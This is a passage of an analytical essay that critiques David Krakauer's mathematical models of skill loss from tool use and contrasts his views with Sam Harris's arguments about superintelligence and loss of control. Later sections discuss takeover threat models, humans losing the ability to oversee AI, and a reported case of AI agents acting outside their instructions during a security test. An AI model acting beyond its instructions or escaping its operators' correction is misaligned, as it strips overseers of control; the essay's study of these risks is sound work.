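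The printed formula also contradicts the text around it. Krakauer writes that when a task exceeds the mind's capacity, people who lose the tool can perform worse than if they had never had it, and his example is an abacus used on a large task. But the transferable fraction in the formula cannot fall below zero, so the time can never exceed 200 and the retained gain can never be negative. In his abacus example, the formula gives a retained gain of 0.87.

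Danaher's notepad example raises a similar problem for Krakauer's account. A notepad hides nothing, but people use it for thoughts too long to hold in their heads, so under this account it would count as a tool that diminishes its users. That seems wrong, because writing things down does not obviously make anyone worse at thinking.

### The population trap

Krakauer next applies the idea to a whole society. Each person either learns a skill or outsources it to a tool, and people gradually switch to whichever option has the lower cost in the model. With the values he uses, the cost of learning is always 11.2. The cost of outsourcing is 1.6 when everyone does it but about 13 when almost nobody else does, because the tool then fails 60 percent of the time and each failure has a very high cost. If more than about 41 percent of people start with the skill, everyone eventually learns it; if fewer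 do, everyone ends up outsourcing.

Krakauer says that a whole society can get stuck relying on a tool even when it would be better off if most people had the skill. But by his own figures, the cost per person is 1.6 when everyone outsources and 11.2 when everyone is competent, so the competent society is the one stuck in the worse state.

The trap also requires the tool to become more reliable as more people depend on it. In this example, it never fails when everyone depends on it. Many people worry that failures will become more likely, or more damaging, when nobody remembers how to do without the tool. If the failure rate rose with dependence, the same equation would have no trap, because outsourcing would become less attractive as it spread. Society would settle at a stable mixture of the two groups.

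Two later models of AI adoption make the trap more plausible, but under narrower conditions. In both, people copy colleagues who are doing well, practice builds skill, and reliance on AI erodes it. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, cite Krakauer's paper but add an opposing effect, in which AI-assisted work loses value as more of it looks alike. Skill loss locks people into relying on AI only when it outweighs this effect.

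Frigerio and colleagues also find that treating everyone as having average skill exaggerates the trap. If fully skilled unaided work is worth 1, this simplification makes two stable outcomes possible when AI-assisted work is worth anything from 0.33 to 0.92. When they follow each person's skill separately, in one set of simulations, that range shrinks to about 0.79 to 0.96. People who still work unaided stay more skilled than average, so their colleagues continue to see good unaided work that is worth copying.

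In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) asks when a population that relies on AI will return to working without it. In the simplest version of his model, this depends on how fast people relearn a skill, not on how fast they lost it. A person who gives up AI starts out unskilled, and others will follow only if that person becomes good enough before returning to AI. With his default settings, people give up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth less than 32% of an expert's. If they relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 49%. If this is right, refresher courses could do more to keep dependence reversible than efforts to slow the loss of skill.

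### Agentic reversal

In the cases so far, the person chooses the goal. Krakauer also considers the case where the tool chooses it, which he calls agentic reversal. He divides a task into memory, operations and policy, where policy means choosing what to do and what to aim for. The agent is whichever party sets the policy, and the instrument is the one that carries it out.

When a person is unsure of the goal, and a tool is at least as good as they are at memory and operations and better at policy, the task finishes sooner on average if the tool holds the policy. Krakauer assumes that the policy goes to whichever party finishes sooner, so the tool becomes the agent. To take the role back, the person would have to internalize the tool's way of choosing goals. If that is far larger than anything a person can learn, the gate in the retained-gain formula closes and they cannot internalize it.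 This is much closer to familiar worries about powerful AI than anything Krakauer argued in 2016.

The argument works best when the goal is a fact that the person does not know. A patient with an undiagnosed illness does better if the more accurate diagnostician decides what to treat. The argument is weaker when people are unsure what they want, because there may be no correct answer for the tool to find. Finishing sooner is a poor reason to let someone else choose a career, for example. The claim that people cannot take the role back is also too strong, because the mathematics shows only that they cannot match the tool. A patient can dismiss a doctor without learning medicine, though the risk of worse treatment may keep most people from doing so.

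### Why opaque tools always win in the model

Krakauer claims that a sufficiently opaque tool destroys competence "however skilled the user". Suppose a navigator with competence 0.9 has a GPS device with transparency 0.25 but never uses it for any step. Reliance is zero, so the first equation gives an initial rate of change in competence of 1 × (0.25 − 0.9) = −0.65. Competence falls even though the navigator does all the navigating, dropping below 0.5 after about one unit of time and approaching 0.25. Even if the device is removed, setting availability to zero, the equations still bring competence to 0.25 and hold it there.

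Krakauer says that his model covers only people who always work with tools, and that all learning in it happens through tools. But a driver who ignores the GPS and reads the road signs is learning from the road, whereas in the equation this practice can teach only what the device reveals.

His simulations also cap a person's starting competence at the tool's transparency, on the grounds that a user cannot start above what the tool exposes. The expert navigator therefore starts at 0.25, below the threshold at which reliance rises sharply. The conclusion that skill offers no protection against opaque tools comes largely from this assumption.

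The tipping points do not depend on it. In the models of Lambiotte and of Frigerio and colleagues, unaided practice can restore full skill whatever the tool is like, yet two stable outcomes still appear. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, reach the same result for a single learner. They show that if the learner hands over a fixed share of tasks, skill settles at one level, wherever it started. Two outcomes appear only when the learner hands over more tasks when the AI does better than they do and fewer when it does worse.

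In Huang and Vishnoi's model, better AI makes a learner more likely to end up dependent. Krakauer's two equations have no term for the tool's quality. An excellent navigation device and a poor one have the same effect if they are equally available and transparent, unless the fixed threshold of 0.5 is meant to represent quality.

The equations also leave out what people do with the effort they save. Danaher's 2018 paper *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* sets out an argument, based on the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, that mental effort is limited, so a tool that takes over trivial work leaves more for important work. The writer Nicholas Carr replies that relying on such tools may wear down the ability to do the important work too. Krakauer mentions that handing over steps frees mental capacity, but his model doesn't include any use for that capacity, so it can represent only Carr's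 side of the dispute.

### Evidence and a proposed experiment

Krakauer writes in his abstract that he tested the model against several independent data sets. He collected no new data and chose the baseline values instead of estimating them. The thresholds of 0.38 and 0.87 illustrate how such a system can behave, and they change easily. Halving *β*, the speed at which people take up an available tool, shifts them to about 0.56 and 0.97.

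Krakauer fitted only one curve, using a meta-analysis of 53 studies of how skills fade without practice. It gives a half-life of about 48 days for cognitive skills and about 106 days for physical skills. This is good evidence that people forget, but it doesn't test for tipping points.

Krakauer rates the evidence as strong for seven parts of the model and moderate for three. Those three are the existence of two stable states, the growing gap between capability and competence, and the capacity limit. He says these three have only correlational support and should count as predictions.

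Some of the "strong" grades are too generous. The grade for transparency rests on studies of GPS use and a comparison of GPS with maps. Krakauer argues that GPS use causes the decline in spatial memory, because heavier users did not begin with a poorer sense of direction. But the drivers rated their own sense of direction, and these ratings were a poor guide to their ability. The comparison with maps tested memory of particular walks, not lasting skill. The grade for the protective effect of prior learning rests on a comparison of pilots, drivers and abacus experts, who differ in far more than how much they learned first. For the population trap, Krakauer cites economic research on automation and the demand for labor, which does not measure whether anyone lost a skill. He acknowledges that no study has measured competence, reliance and availability together in one system.

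Krakauer proposes an experiment in which researchers would gradually make a tool more available to a group of people until their unaided performance collapsed, then gradually make it less available to them. If he is right, their unaided performance will recover only when the tool is much less available than it was at the collapse. He also proposes testing whether it matters if students get the tool first or learn the skill first, and predicts that the two groups will end up in lasting opposite states.

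The first experiment would have to change availability slowly. If people take time to relearn, their performance will lag as availability falls, which will look like hysteresis. If the half-life is 48 days, researchers would need to wait about six months at each level for the effects of the previous level to mostly fade. They would also need a second group that stayed at one level throughout, because repeated testing is itself practice.

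It would be worth continuing until the tool was gone entirely, because the models predict different outcomes at that point. With a transparent tool, Krakauer's equations predict a full and fairly quick recovery. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume that people need some existing skill to learn more, so in their model someone who has lost nearly all their skill barely recovers even after the tool is taken away. They fitted their forgetting rates to published studies, including the Turkish mathematics trial, but they used a single result from each, which is enough to set a rate but not to test the rest of the model.

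## The disagreement over AI risk, 2016 to 2026

AI catastrophe came up only briefly in the *Waking Up* episode of July 2016. While discussing self-driving cars, Krakauer said he was "somewhat frustrated" by "the AI doom and gloom debate". He described people in technology arguing over whether a machine would turn on humanity and use people as batteries, as in *The Matrix*. He wanted them to talk about competitive artifacts, which he said were already affecting people's brains. Harris did not challenge this and turned to cursive handwriting.

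Much later, Harris asked whether humanity was going through a bottleneck that made this century more important than most. Krakauer said he did and didn't think so, and suggested that the first writing on clay tablets may have been a greater event than anything recent. Harris answered that writing never gave one person the power to destroy the species. He gave the example of biological terrorism and added "any other destructive technology that can get away from us", which could include AI, though he didn't name it. Krakauer replied that much of this was "quantitative, not qualitative", and mentioned gunpowder and the machine guns of the First World War.

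That is a fair description of most weapons. A machine gun kills more people than a musket, but both leave survivors, who can change their tactics or make peace. A weapon that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it, so that difference in quantity would matter as much as a difference in kind. Krakauer does seem to care about extinction. When Harris said that even a painless end to humanity would be terrible because it would prevent perhaps billions of years of happiness and creativity, Krakauer agreed that "delicate, rare things should be preserved".

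### Harris's argument

Harris could have objected to the remark about doom and gloom, because he had argued the opposite in June, before the episode came out, in his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016). He said that anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming must reject one of three assumptions.

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. Brains consist of atoms and have general intelligence, so other arrangements of atoms could have it too. Harris had made the same point a year earlier in a short essay, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015).
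2. People will go on improving their machines, because intelligence is so valuable. The pace doesn't matter, he said, and only something as bad as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact would stop them for good.
3. Human beings are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. Harris imagined a scale running from a chicken up to John von Neumann and said it very likely continues far beyond him. Speed alone would be enough. Circuits work about a million times faster than biochemistry, so a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers could do 20,000 years of their work in a week.

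These assumptions lead to a superintelligence. To argue that it could cause a disaster, Harris added that machines smarter than people would start to improve themselves, and that we could lose control of the process. He feared that "the slightest divergence between their goals and our own could destroy us", though he thought an attack by malicious robots unlikely. People don't hate ants, he said, and sometimes step over them on the sidewalk, but they don't spare the ants on a building site.

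Harris worried that even a perfectly safe superintelligence could put most people out of work and make a few others trillionaires. He also worried that if a six-month lead were equal to 500,000 years of research, a mere rumor that an American company was about to switch on a superintelligence might provoke Russia or China into desperate action. He called for a kind of Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race and how to build AI that serves human interests, which researchers call the alignment problem.

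Krakauer accepts more of this than his remark about doom suggests. On the podcast he defended the idea that brains process information, and near the end he called the advance of technology "kind of inevitable". He proposed no ceiling on intelligence. He dismissed the vengeful machine of *The Matrix*, which Harris doesn't expect either. They disagree about what would happen once a machine is very capable and how much attention the question deserves now.

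Harris has kept returning to the subject on his podcast, *Making Sense*. In 2025 he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who believe that superintelligence would end humanity. The episode summary attributes that belief to the guests and not to Harris, though he had come close to it in his 2016 talk, where he found it "very difficult to see" how AI wouldn't destroy us or lead us to destroy ourselves. Soares told him that nobody is close to aiming AI systems in a way that would last as they grew into superintelligences. Soares's claim addresses a gap in the 2016 talk, which gave little reason to expect the goals of people and machines to diverge.

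In April 2026 Harris spoke to the technology ethicist Tristan Harris (no relation) for an episode called *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*. They discussed the race between AI companies, executives who seem indifferent to the risk of extinction, and whether the United States and China could cooperate on safety. The race was already part of the TED talk, but by 2026 it had become the main topic.

The same month, in an interview for *The Great Simplification*, Harris sounded more like Krakauer. He said that people who love books now struggle to read for an hour, that they interrupt films they want to watch by picking up their phones, and that AI would make all this worse. He proposed political as well as personal remedies. He expects few people to become saints, so he wants to "outsource our wisdom to our institutions", with laws and incentives that lead ordinary people to behave well. Krakauer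 had also used the word "outsource" in 2016, when he feared that people would outsource their decisions.

### Krakauer's argument

Two months after the podcast, in his essay for Nautilus, Krakauer wrote that he feared "an aggressive App, imperfect and partial, that diminishes autonomy", not HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He expected people to end up like the Lotus Eaters in the *Odyssey*, sailors who tasted a plant so delicious that they no longer wanted to go home. Odysseus had to force them, weeping, back to the ships. The comparison suits his argument because the sailors were happy where they were, and if recommender systems and navigation apps do weaken judgment, their users may never complain.

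By 2023 chatbots had led newspapers to cover the risk of human extinction from AI, and Krakauer raised the subject himself in an interview on *The Jim Rutt Show*. He asked Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, whether the alarm was genuine or an odd form of marketing. He complained that the debate ignored precedents for regulating technology. Biologists agreed to a moratorium within a few years of learning to splice DNA. Governments signed nuclear treaties in the 1960s. Traffic lights, seat belts and driving tests helped to cut deaths per mile driven by about 95 percent over a century. Krakauer wanted modest rules based on such experience and thought the sweeping proposals then circulating were ridiculous.

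He also doubted that language models were intelligent. He pointed out that GPT-4 was worse at arithmetic than a 1970s pocket calculator with one kilobyte of memory. Its makers could connect it to a calculator, but a person can learn an abacus so well that they can calculate without one. Krakauer was applying his test for a complementary artifact, with the language model as the user. He also mentioned the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of such models to libraries, which hold established knowledge but do not make discoveries.

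David Krakauer, the neuroscientist John Krakauer and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell turned these doubts into a distinction between capability and intelligence in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). For them, intelligence means solving many kinds of problem quickly and with little effort by adapting a few compact ideas. Physicists, for example, use the inverse square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator contains many efficient routines but cannot adapt any of them to a new purpose, so it is capable without being intelligent. A good mathematician does "more with less", while language models, trained on enormous amounts of text, seem to do "more with more".

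On this account, no one has yet shown that language models are intelligent. But Krakauer and colleagues expect many of the models' capabilities to exceed those of people, just as calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for over a century.

The show notes for The Generalist's September interview with Krakauer, *Maintaining Human Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), paraphrase his view that language models are "a more immediate threat" than the existential risks people usually discuss. They also say he considers "cognitive atrophy", the wasting of the ability to think, the greatest threat from AI.

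In November 2026, in a Nautilus article with Christopher Kempes, Krakauer addressed superintelligence directly, but only as a hypothetical, asking what scientists would do if machines were soon to solve every useful problem. Kempes and Krakauer compare this to the arrival of aliens who already know everything we hope to discover. Scientists would still have plenty to do, they say, because learning what the aliens know might take generations. They see science as a search for understanding as well as a source of useful results, just as people still run marathons although cars are faster, and Swiss firms still make mechanical watches although quartz keeps better time.

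Harris had also used aliens in his TED talk. He borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a more advanced alien civilization tells humanity to get ready for its arrival in 50 years. Russell and Harris think the obvious response is urgency, because nobody knows what the visitors will do. Kempes and Krakauer's scientists can spend generations learning from their aliens only if the aliens let them. Their other examples rest on a similar assumption. Chess tournaments, for instance, remain human contests because organizers ban computer help and can enforce the ban. Harris doubts that people could still enforce such rules on a superintelligence.

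### Nearer harm and larger harm

The Generalist's two summaries make different claims, because one threat can be more immediate than another without being greater, as a cold is more immediate than a heart attack ten years away. Krakauer has mostly argued for paying attention to competitive artifacts because they are already here. The experiments show that some students learn less when a tool does their work, but this isn't evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Harris called it a "total non sequitur" to answer a warning about superintelligence by saying it was 50 years away, since nobody knows how long it would take to make one safe.

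A better reply for Krakauer would be that attention is limited and should go to problems people know how to act on. For example, a school can change how its pupils use chatbots this year, but in 2016 Harris admitted that he had no solution beyond asking more people to think about the problem.

The two dangers are also connected, because people who can no longer do a task without AI will find it hard to tell when the AI is doing it badly. In the trial with 52 software developers, the group with an AI assistant fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise the assistant. If that pattern holds generally, preventing the harm Krakauer worries about would also reduce the risk Harris worries about. Rutt took a similar view in 2023. He listed the loss of basic skills as one of several risks from AI, alongside police states and, further off,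 an out-of-control superintelligence, and saw no need to choose between them.

### Capability without intelligence

Even if Krakauer and his colleagues are right that language models lack intelligence as they define it, that doesn't refute Harris's argument, which depends on what a machine can do. A system that planned a cyberattack by brute force, using vast amounts of electricity, would be just as dangerous as one that planned it elegantly.

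The distinction does matter if brute force fails in unfamiliar situations. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but threatens nobody, because it does nothing else. To take control from people who were resisting, a machine would have to cope with events unlike anything in its training. If language models only recombine their training data, they might do well on every test and still fail to cope with such events. This is probably the strongest reason the 2025 paper gives for doubting Harris, although the paper is about intelligence and doesn't discuss catastrophe.

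A recent mathematical result has weakened the library comparison that Krakauer borrowed from Gopnik in 2023. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The decades-old problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't. An internal model found the argument, and proof-checking software confirmed a formal version. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* described the result that month in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* No library held the answer, so the comparison no longer fits the best systems.

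A short proof need not come from a compact mechanism. Solving in five pages a problem that had defeated mathematicians for decades certainly looks like doing more with less, but the model may have tried and discarded an enormous number of arguments, using machinery that nobody could summarize. That would reverse Krakauer's coin toss example, in which a simple process produces a long record. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out, so Krakauer can still deny that it is intelligent in his sense, though it is much harder for him to say that it cannot go beyond what people already know.

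Mathematics is still an unusually favorable setting for AI, because software can immediately check whether a model's proof is correct. No comparable check exists for running a company or deceiving a government.

### Precedent and motive

Krakauer was already recommending in 2016 that people look to precedent. Near the end of the podcast, he said that people worried about CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, should remember how much humans have already changed their own biology, for instance through diet. Precedents help only if the new case resembles them in relevant ways, and his own examples differ a good deal from one another.

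Cars became safer because engineers and lawmakers studied accidents and made changes. That method requires people to survive the early failures. Harris thinks "we only have one chance" to correctly set up a superintelligence that can alter itself. The nuclear record is less comforting than Krakauer suggested. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, the Soviet Union refused, and the treaties Krakauer had in mind came only after the two countries had nearly gone to war over Cuba.

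Krakauer's best example is gene splicing. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments before anyone had been hurt, and the following year they met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on rules for resuming them. The halt is good evidence against Harris's claim that only a disaster could stop people from improving a technology. But it is an odd precedent for modest regulation, because a moratorium on research is a very sweeping measure.

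Rutt objected that AI is moving much faster than these technologies did and costs far less. He said that the first atomic bomb cost about $300 billion in today's money (the true figure is nearer $30 billion) and that anyone could adapt a small AI model for $1,000. Krakauer could answer that Harris fears larger models than these. The most capable systems still need enormous data centers, which governments can find and inspect.

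Companies can profit from alarm, which makes their products sound powerful, and from reassurance, which makes those products easier to sell. In 2016 Harris complained that some AI researchers were too reassuring. Rutt agreed with Krakauer that the loudest warnings were partly an attempt to get money, but he still thought a superintelligence could one day be a serious danger.

### From capability to loss of control

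Harris's assumptions also have weaknesses. The existence of brains proves that matter can be intelligent, but not that computers of the present kind can match brains in every ability. His claim that any progress is enough, however slow, is mathematically false, because someone who covers half the remaining distance every minute makes progress forever and never arrives. Both objections are much weaker now that AI has improved, but they still apply to predictions about AI far beyond human ability.

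The claim that a machine could do 20,000 years of work in a week is a bigger exaggeration. A machine might need far more steps than a brain to complete a thought, so we can't infer how fast it thinks from the speed of its circuits. Much research also depends on physical events that take time. A fast enough machine could do a century of pure mathematics in an afternoon, but a drug trial would still have to wait for patients to get better or worse.

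Harris relied mainly on the comparison with ants to get from capability to disaster, and it is the weakest part of the talk. The comparison shows that a powerful creature can do terrible harm without malice. But ants did not design human beings, and they cannot test us, retrain us or switch us off. For people to lose control of an AI system, it would need aims that conflict with theirs and the means to pursue them, and its operators would have to fail to notice or correct this in time. Harris asserted most of this without arguing for it.

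There is now some evidence that such failures happen. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that large numbers of OpenAI agents had acted outside their instructions during a security test. This supports Harris's worry about supervision, but it doesn't establish that people would be unable to regain control, since investigators could reconstruct what the agents had done.

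An obedient AI system could also cause a catastrophe, for example by helping one person make a plague. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power a superintelligence would confer, including how easily people could use it to create dangerous technologies. He thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and then wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether. Krakauer's remarks about *The Matrix*, HAL and *Terminator* fit that description. Harris's example of the bioterrorist in the 2016 episode is close to Nielsen's concern, though Harris didn't connect it with AI at the time.

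In 2016, Harris asked for a Manhattan Project for alignment. Nielsen warns that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. Such a project could therefore make a rogue system less likely while hastening the development of AI that could help a bioterrorist.

### Does agentic reversal bring them closer?

In Krakauer's July 2026 model, agentic reversal happens when a person lets a tool choose the goal because the task then finishes sooner. The model gives a reason, missing from Harris's TED talk, why people might give up control willingly. They can lose control without any conflict with a machine, because they accept help that is better than what they could do alone.

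But the model measures the outcome by how quickly the task is done, so it cannot represent a tool that efficiently pursues the wrong goal, which is Harris's starting concern. Together, the two arguments suggest a more worrying possibility than either man has described. People could hand over decisions because the tool decides well, lose the ability to judge its decisions, and then fail to notice when its aims diverge from their own. Four months after Krakauer published the model, he and Kempes instead asked in an essay what scientists would find to do after superintelligence, and answered that they would have more to do than ever.
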